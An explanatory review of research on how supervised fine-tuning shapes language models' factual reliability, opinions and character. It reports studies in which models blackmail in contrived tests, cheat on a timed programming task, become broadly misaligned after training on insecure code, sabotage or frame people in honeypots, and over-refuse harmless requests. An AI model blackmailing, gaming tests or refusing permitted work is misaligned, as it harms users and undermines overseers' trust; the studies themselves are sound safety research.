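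The problem disappears when the model can see everything the expert relied on, for example when the prompt includes the article to be summarised. This helps answer a reader's objection to Goldberg's essay, which was that the SFT models in the InstructGPT study made things up less often than GPT-3, and even less often than the models that had gone on to RL. Ouyang and colleagues measured this on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the expert and the model have the same information, but Schulman's argument is about questions that the model has to answer from memory.

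### What happens when a model learns new facts

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S on simple questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and varied the share of facts that were new to the model. For each question they collected 170 answers from the base model, using ten prompts, and counted the fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with between 0% and 100% unknown facts.

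The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts were harmless, and removing them made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the training set, and its accuracy had dropped further the more unknown facts the set contained. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

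$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning an unknown fact hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped it. The same pattern appeared on question types absent from the training data, but the effects were less than half as large.

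The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Schulman's argument explains why a model would guess when it doesn't know the answer, but doesn't so easily explain why it would start giving wrong answers to questions it could answer before.

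Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated the reason in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by teaching a small Qwen model invented facts about entities. Some entities had realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, and others had random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while the identifiers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. Both kinds should have done similar harm if the model were simply learning to answer regardless of what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar ones already stored, so that learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model knows about Milan. Similarly, in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, training on one demonstration changed the probabilities of other responses.

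This is good evidence about how models lose facts, but weaker evidence against Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on facts the model had known before training, so they didn't measure whether it guessed more about facts it had never known. A model can also easily tell a random identifier from a name, and might learn to guess about one without guessing about the other.

Gekhman and colleagues reduced a model's wrong answers by changing its training set. Half the facts in the set were unknown to the model, and they replaced those answers with "I don't know". Before the change, the model answered every test question and got 43% right. After it, at the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and right answers fell from 43 to about 36. Accuracy on the answered questions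 was still 61.8% after 50 passes over the training data.

### Rewriting demonstrations to fit the student

Real demonstrations are harder to fix than trivia questions because a single response may contain a dozen claims, some within the base model's knowledge and some outside it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared ways to limit training responses to that knowledge. They started from 3,468 prompts and responses written by volunteers for the Open Assistant project, and introduced two methods.

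- Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own response to a factual prompt. Another model checks each claim against Wikipedia and writes a new response from the claims that pass.
- Recall Rewrite keeps the human response as its starting point. For each factual claim, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each of them twice. The claim stays if at least two questions bring out an answer that supports it and no more than two bring out one that contradicts it. The stronger model then removes the other claims, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

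About 79% of the factual claims passed the recall test with Qwen 3 4B. The researchers then asked the trained models about 500 entities from many fields and, separately, asked them for biographies of 500 people. The table shows the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker found supported, excluding refusals.

| Model and training responses | Supported, entities | Refusals, entities | Supported, biographies | Refusals, biographies |
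|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, original | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Qwen 3 4B, Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 1 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Qwen 3 4B, Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 |
| OLMo 3 7B, original | 77.9% | 6 | 37.3% | 3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 40 | 47.3% | 120 |

Recall Rewrite worked largely by making the models more cautious. Judging from the figures, unsupported claims in Qwen's biographies fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. Most refusals concerned entities that the ordinary SFT model had made things up about. However, the model also refused some questions about well-known entities, and it turned down 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following, mostly requests for creative writing. FLAME, an earlier method that trains on the base model's own responses without checking them, did not help.

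Becker and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment on Qwen. They trained three versions on the same prompts with the same 302 refusals, and varied only the factual claims in the other responses. When all of those claims were known to the base model, the trained model refused to write 214 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims in the rest were supported. When half were known, it refused 13, and 39.5% of the claims in the rest were supported. When none were known, it refused four, and 39.1% were supported. Although the number of refusals in the training data stayed the same, the model learned to refuse in the right places only when the other demonstrations contained only claims known to the base model.

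The comparison is imperfect because the responses with no known claims were somewhat shorter, and it covers only one small model and one small dataset. Checking every claim this way in a dataset of a million demonstrations would also be expensive. Still, Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta took care to keep Llama 3's instruction data in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. Developers who do want to add new facts can use documents, since models learn facts better from documents than from chats.

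### Does guessing start in pretraining?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to pretraining and attributes its persistence to the way developers test models. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains errors from pretraining by starting with a simpler task, sorting true statements from plausible errors. A language model can do this by checking whether it gives a statement a probability above some threshold. If it can't sort the statements reliably, it will also generate errors. When wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate in generating is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. Birthdays follow no pattern,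 so a model can learn them only one by one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear just once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The student with ten possible birth years fits this description, since its probabilities are perfectly calibrated and nine out of ten of its answers are wrong. The theorem also covers training on prompts with correct responses, so it applies to SFT as well as pretraining. To that extent, Kalai et al. and Schulman describe the same effect of the likelihood objective at different stages of training.

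Kalai and colleagues also argue that benchmarks reward guessing, a point absent from Schulman's argument. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, naming one of ten equally likely years earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who select models by their scores will favour those that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point and the same guess earns −0.8 on average, so abstaining is better.

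These explanations make different predictions but mostly don't conflict. If imitation causes guessing, changing only the demonstrations should change how often a model guesses, and it did in the experiment with 302 refusals. If pretraining statistics matter, errors should be most common for facts that the pretraining data rarely mention, whatever the demonstrations look like. If interference matters, there should be errors about things that resemble the newly learned facts. The interference explanation conflicts with Schulman's account only over why a model loses facts it used to know.

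According to the argument about benchmarks, guessing will survive later training, or return, as long as the main tests reward it. Becker and colleagues' results for the official OLMo 3 7B models count against a strong version of this. Of 500 requested biographies, the model refused to write nine after SFT, 200 after preference optimisation and 229 after RL, while the share of supported claims in those it did write rose from 30.7% to 51.8%.

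## How much of a model's character comes from its demonstrations?

Developers usually collect demonstrations to teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems, but the responses also contain opinions, moods and habits that nobody chose. Together these form something like a character, which shows in the side the model takes on a disputed question, what it refuses to do, and how it responds when a user keeps saying it is wrong.

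### Opinions on 550 questions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked one part of a model's character, the opinions it expresses, through SFT and preference optimisation. They picked 550 questions from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions call for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, rather than a fact, such as its current immigration rate.

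At regular points during training, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o read every answer and estimated the probability that it supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The model's value on topic $T$ is the average of these estimates:

$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\right], \qquad s \in \{\text{support},\ \text{neutral},\ \text{oppose}\}$$

Here $x$ is a question on the topic and $y$ is one of the model's answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and found 92% agreement.

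Four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on two datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 machine-written demonstrations, mostly of everyday tasks.

Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points. That share came within the margin of error of its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by one point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts match the stances most common in each dataset. Among examples related to the 550 questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

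This match is expected under the likelihood objective. But the label "neutral" makes WildChat sound a little more balanced than it is. In a sample of 500 neutral examples, 62% were refusals to discuss the question and 38% were balanced answers. The student mostly learned GPT-3.5's reluctance to discuss politics, from a dataset that people use to teach general instruction-following.

### When preference training changes opinions

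Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with three preference optimisation methods. PPO trains a separate model to score responses and uses RL to raise the scores, with a penalty for straying from the SFT model. DPO trains directly on pairs of responses, making the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against the SFT model. SimPO also uses pairs, but without the comparison to the SFT model and with a fixed target margin between the two responses.

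Preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, mostly preserved the opinions set by SFT. The researchers call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and PPO by 20. On abortion, no method moved any stance by more than 13 points.

The likely reason is that the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. A model can't learn which position to prefer from two answers that take the same one. To test this, the researchers had a larger Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one set of models with the supporting answers marked as preferred and another with the labels reversed. The table shows by how many percentage points the preferred stance on immigration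 rose in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | WildChat SFT, support preferred | WildChat SFT, opposition preferred | Alpaca SFT, support preferred | Alpaca SFT, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 8 | 7 | 37 |
| DPO | 53 | 46 | 28 | 26 |
| SimPO | 15 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

DPO clearly can change a model's opinions when the data contrast them. On abortion, it raised the WildChat model's share of opposing answers by 90 points, although Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO moves a model only partway when the preferred stance conflicts with what SFT taught. They attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty that keeps the model close to its SFT version, but that can't be the whole explanation, because PPO moved the Alpaca model by 37 points under the same kind of penalty. Perhaps the WildChat model took sides so rarely that PPO had few opposing answers to reward.

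So the opinions from SFT last mainly because later training data rarely conflicts with them. The study used small models and measured their answers to political questions, which may poorly predict how they behave when completing a task.

### Gemini with and without its later training

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared conduct as well as answers in production models. The company's interpretability researchers applied only SFT, using Gemini's own training mixture, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared these models with the released versions, which had also gone through RL and the other later stages.

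The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how often a model chose wrongly in an ethical dilemma, and how often it noticed that it was being tested
- how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it answered harmful ones
- whether it cheated on a programming task, where it had to speed up an algorithm and a script it was not allowed to edit measured the time
- how often various undesirable behaviours appeared in its responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users

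The SFT-only and released versions had very similar scores on these tests. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene to make Gemini safer. They warned against applying the finding to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

There are good reasons for that caution. One reader commented that Google's RL for safety might be weak, in which case the result provides little evidence about what stronger RL would do. Another asked how the pretrained models behaved before SFT. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT. The result also doesn't make RL irrelevant to character, because an earlier model could acquire a trait through RL and then write demonstrations that pass it on to a student through SFT.

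### Why deleting bad examples often fails

If SFT causes an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to find the demonstrations that show it, delete them and train again. Google DeepMind reported in a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, that this often works surprisingly badly. It examined three traits of Gemini after SFT:

- Negative emotion appears when a user tells the model again and again that it is wrong.
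- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026, which the researchers tested by asking for summaries of 800 documents dated that year.
- Blackmail occurs in a highly contrived test, where the model comes across compromising information about someone and can use it as leverage.

To find the source of the traits, the researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, with a different set of responses each time. They drew the prompts at random from the SFT data for Olmo 3, a model that shows none of the three traits after SFT. One set of responses was the original one from Olmo's data, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

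Blackmail and date confusion persisted only when Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than another of the models, had written the responses. Negative emotion, by contrast, depended little on which model wrote the responses, but fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's. These results count against several of the seven explanations the researchers had listed for why filtering failed.

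| Explanation | Why filtering would fail | Standing after the teacher swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak versions of the trait | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Text unrelated to the trait carries it | Unlikely, in the researchers' view |
| Persona from pretraining | The model learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it has read about Gemini | Unlikely in its simplest form, since the three traits behave differently |
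| Persona from post-training | The remaining responses still suggest an assistant with the trait | Still possible |
| Gaps in the prompts | The data never show what to do, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened, except for negative emotion |
| Harmful prompts | Some prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Weakened, except for negative emotion |
| Fixed by pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Weakened, except for negative emotion |

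The next experiment mixed responses from Gemini and the Olmo teachers. Of the 10,000 prompts, 540 had led Gemini or the Olmo teachers to play a role, and 734 had led them to mention a date. The student blackmailed when it was trained on Gemini's responses to the role-play prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest, but not when the sources were reversed, even though about 95% of the responses were then Gemini's. Date confusion likewise depended on whose responses to the date prompts were used. Yet when the researchers dropped either group of prompts and kept Gemini's responses to all the others, the corresponding trait hardly changed.

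The difference between swapping and dropping makes sense in terms of the loss. Deleting a demonstration removes one push towards the trait, and the student then handles similar prompts by generalising from the remaining Gemini responses. Replacing the response adds a push towards something else on that same prompt. It is less clear why the remaining responses still lead to blackmail. The researchers suspect that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and milder signs of that tendency may be spread through much of its writing. Blackmail increased when Olmo's data included Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset.

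The comparison with Olmo may make Olmo look better than it is, because after its own SFT it almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail. This is less of a problem in the main comparison, where every student was Gemini 3 Flash. The students trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the others, but they also took it least often when they did notice it.

### The same pattern in open models

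Arthur Conmy repeated the blackmail experiment without access to Gemini. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, the teacher is Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in nearly every run of the test, and the student is an NVIDIA chat model. Training on 20,000 of Gemma's responses raised the student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26%, but keeping them and having a third model answer them cut it to 8.7%. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model that Conmy trained on Gemma's responses blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, so the behavior does not always transfer.

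Conmy also tested whether a student becomes gloomy because it learns that it is Gemma, a model with a reputation for despair. Removing every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but left it just as gloomy. This is further evidence against the idea that a model simply adopts what it read about a named assistant in pretraining.

Other traits are also hard to remove by filtering demonstrations, perhaps for a different reason. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 demonstrations and looked for the sources of seven behaviours, including left-leaning answers, bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the demonstrations by several methods, such as asking a language model or tracing gradients, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained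 again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing demonstrations at random. Only about 0.2% of the demonstrations contained anything like "your feelings are valid", but the model said it as often after filtering as before.

Training on programming problems alone also brought out left-leaning and both-sides answers. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits before SFT, as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like data would elicit them. Changing the demonstrations didn't always change the model's habits. When they stripped the bold type from the data, the model used bold in as many answers as before.

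Refusal was the exception, because it fell when the demonstrations that seemed to encourage it were removed. Training on programming problems alone didn't produce refusal, but adding the removed demonstrations to them did. Filtering also worked well in a control experiment where half of the data was risky financial advice, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A language model flagged 97% of the bad examples, and removing everything it flagged cut the rate of misaligned answers from 19% to zero. So filtering can work when a trait comes from a distinct part of the data. Rosser and Lee used a small sample and trained only a limited set of added parameters, so full-scale SFT may teach more of these habits directly.

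### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
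4. Ordinary SFT trains the student on the rest, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training, the student sometimes answers "cat", and it does so far more often than before. Filtering the data for the trait could not prevent this, because the data never mention animals.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains how it could happen when teacher and student start from the same parameters, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) sets out. The idea is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Suppose a small parameter change $\Delta_T$ gave the teacher its trait. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ records how the outputs respond to each parameter. A student that takes one small step of size $\eta$ to match those outputs changes its own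 parameters by about $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$. The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The dot product of the student's and teacher's parameter updates is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the teacher acquired the trait by a gradient step, the student's step also favours the trait. The argument holds only if both models have the same Jacobian $J$, and models with different starting parameters would have different ones.

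Gemini 3 Flash took on traits from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind argues against subliminal learning as the explanation, partly because the two models had different starting parameters. Recent experiments conflict on whether subliminal learning requires shared starting parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, and reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer in base models that did not share starting parameters, pretraining data, size or architecture.

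The two 2026 studies that examine training methods also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only small added matrices. Nief and colleagues found that it does, and that the effect disappears when all parameters are trained. They also found the effect fragile. In one setting, a student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50% of its answers when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, was the same as in training. With no system prompt, it named them in 13%, close to the original model's 9%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that LoRA isn't necessary. It studies base models, while Nief and colleagues study chat models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

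Other Gemini results are harder to reconcile with subliminal learning. The student showed less date confusion than its teacher but more blackmail, and the teacher's identity hardly affected negative emotion. A general pull towards the teacher should affect these behaviours more evenly. The subject of the prompts also mattered a great deal. Replacing Gemini's responses to 540 role-play prompts stopped the blackmail, even though more than 9,000 of its other responses were still in the data. If those responses carried a hidden signal, a few hundred ordinary counterexamples were enough to override it.

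### Choosing a teacher

Developers often pick a teacher for its scores in mathematics or coding, and check its responses for errors. These experiments suggest that they should also test the teacher's behaviour on subjects the demonstrations don't cover. Conmy trained a small Llama model on responses from a Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state positions. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 training examples as sensitive on China. When trained without those four, the student still denied about 35% of the documented facts it was asked about, compared with 1% for the original Llama model.

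A second teacher can correct some of this with little extra data. Conmy added 660 prompts about China, and when the more honest Gemma 3 27B answered them, the student's rate of false denials fell to around 5%. With the Qwen model's answers to the same prompts, it rose to 48%. Developers who find a bad trait should therefore consider having a better-behaved model answer the relevant prompts instead of deleting them. The replacement teacher needs the same scrutiny, since the student learns its habits too.

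This repair works only for traits that developers have noticed, and they must also guess which prompts matter. Few people would have looked for the source of blackmail in role-play. Starting with a teacher that behaves well is therefore safer, as is testing the student for the teacher's known faults even when the demonstrations look clean. Good character should pass from teacher to student just as bad character does, so work on one teacher, including expensive RL, can benefit every model that learns from it.

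## When do demonstrated values carry over to new situations?

Developers can demonstrate only a tiny fraction of the situations an assistant will meet, and they hope it will apply the same values to the rest. But any set of demonstrations fits more than one rule. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie. It might favour affordable things, or American things, or just like cream cheese. All three rules give the same answers about cheese, so the SFT loss is the same whichever one the assistant learns. The rules give different answers only when a user asks about something else, such as cars or politics.

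### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known case of a model learning an unexpectedly broad rule is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole the user hadn't asked for. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a quick way to get money and argued for wiping out humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

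*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, after training a model on vulnerable code, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. They also ran a control in which the user wanted nearly identical code for a security course, and training on that version produced little broad misalignment. This suggests that the model had picked up something about why the assistant was writing the code.

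In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect from bad advice. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment, but training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect isn't simply a loss of trained refusals.

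In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the code experiment on four models, with secure code as the control. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions from 0 to 100, where higher is more aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
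| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code lowered the score in every model, although in the two Qwen models even secure code did some damage.

Other models are much harder to corrupt. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. The average increase, as a share of the largest increase possible, was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, though their fine-tuning method may have barely reached the parts of the Qwen model that matter. After fine-tuning on the insecure code, the misalignment rate on the original eight questions averaged 0.00 across all eight models, but discriminatory answers became more common, which those questions don't detect. All the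 runs used one training recipe, so a stronger one might have produced a larger effect.

### What sort of character would write this?

The leading explanation treats a language model as an author. During pretraining, the model learns to continue text by and about many kinds of people and fictional characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. On this account, we can predict a demonstration's effect by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, because training makes the assistant more like that character.

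In terms of probability, the demonstration is evidence about the assistant. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose there are only three possible characters, and each would slip a security hole into someone's code with a different probability.

| Character | Share before training | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Share after one example | Share after two |
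|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 1% | 52% | 2% |
| Careless | 1% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 32% | 78% |

After two examples, the malicious character becomes the most likely author, and a malicious character behaves badly on other subjects too. Real training moves in small steps and never carries out this calculation, but it may have a similar result. If the user instead asks for insecure code to show a class, all three characters would write it about equally often, so the shares hardly change. This would explain the security-course control. Inoculation prompting is based on the same idea. Developers request the bad behaviour in the training prompts so that it no longer suggests a bad character.

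Marks and colleagues point to other odd results that fit the same pattern. A model trained on archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the assistant lived in the 19th century. Another model, trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, responded in German when told it was Pangolin, even though it was trained on no German demonstrations.

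Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Chopra applied to Gemma, to find features that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. Strengthening one of them, called the toxic persona feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar control over four open-weight models, where strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

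Nadaf blocked such a structure during training. Nadaf first took an unmodified Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and extracted a few directions of internal activity that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one when both say the same words. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the result doesn't show that the persona is what causes such behaviour to spread to other situations.

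### Doubts about the evil persona

The security-course control does not always reduce misalignment. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. Under the persona explanation, the insecure code should have produced more misalignment. Nadaf did find the expected difference in how the first training step shifted the model's probabilities, but it was small compared with the shift the two versions shared.

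In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they gave each model 822 prompts from real users and measured how far its internal activity on each prompt lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful responses, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed four of the original models to act evil, the correlation averaged −0.08.

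The form of the data also mattered, as examples written as code produced about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as requests for advice. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on different bad datasets shifted models in similar internal directions, but Li, Dai and colleagues found almost no similarity between the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice in an Olmo model.

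This is good evidence against the idea that a single change makes the model malicious in every situation. It is weaker evidence against a milder version of the persona explanation, in which the model learns that the assistant is malicious in situations resembling the training data. Part of the correlation may also arise simply because, for three of the four datasets, the prompts closest to the training data tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

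Misaligned models also differ in how they describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Among the versions that behaved harmfully, some identified as misaligned and others as aligned. A deceitful character might also claim to be aligned, so a model's self-description is weak evidence of its character.

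Neither side has fully explained why training produces a broad rule when a narrow one, such as giving bad advice only about medicine, would also fit the data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues could train the narrow version only by adding a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. Mixing in good advice on those subjects did not work. The broad version reduced the training loss more than the narrow one for the same size of parameter change, and small disturbances did less to undo it. The broad version also had a larger effect on the model's predictions for pretraining text, as one would expect if it relied on a concept that was already important there. Soligo and colleagues caution that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and they have not tested whether the measures predict how a new model will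 generalise.

### Right actions and the reasons for them

If a model generalises from what a response suggests about its author, a good action may teach it little unless the response also shows why the author chose it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model working as an autonomous agent. The model could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases, averaged over these three tests.

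Nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model reverted to what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers first used Claude to generate scenarios much like the tests, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. SFT on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, even though every demonstration showed the right action in a very similar situation.

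Next, they gave the model an extra instruction while it generated the responses, and deleted that instruction before training. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, reject deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The assistant took the right action with or without the instruction, but its responses contained more ethical reasoning with it. For example, without the instruction, an assistant that inspects damaged ships declined to sabotage a rival system, but reasoned mostly about its own goals and the rival's failings. An assistant given the instruction noted that changing performance data would be falsification, and planned to object through the proper channels. Training on the responses generated with the instruction lowered the rate to about 3%.

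The most efficient data looked nothing like the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The assistant declines to give a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it. The table compares the datasets.

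| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same, without rewriting the prompts | – | 2% |
| The same, without the final rewriting of the responses | – | 19% |

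In the final rewriting step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, and revised the response to match it better. Without this step, the advice data was almost useless, so a conversation about ethics isn't enough, and the quality of the response matters a great deal. It is unclear which improvement mattered, because the rewriting could have improved the assistant's judgement or tone as well as its reasons. The fall from 15% to 3% is ambiguous in the same way, because the extra instruction changed the assistant's attitude as well as the amount of reasoning.

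The stronger argument for the advice data is that it also gave better results than the test-like scenarios on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on data close to a test can improve the score without fixing the underlying problem, and developers can then no longer rely on the test to detect it.

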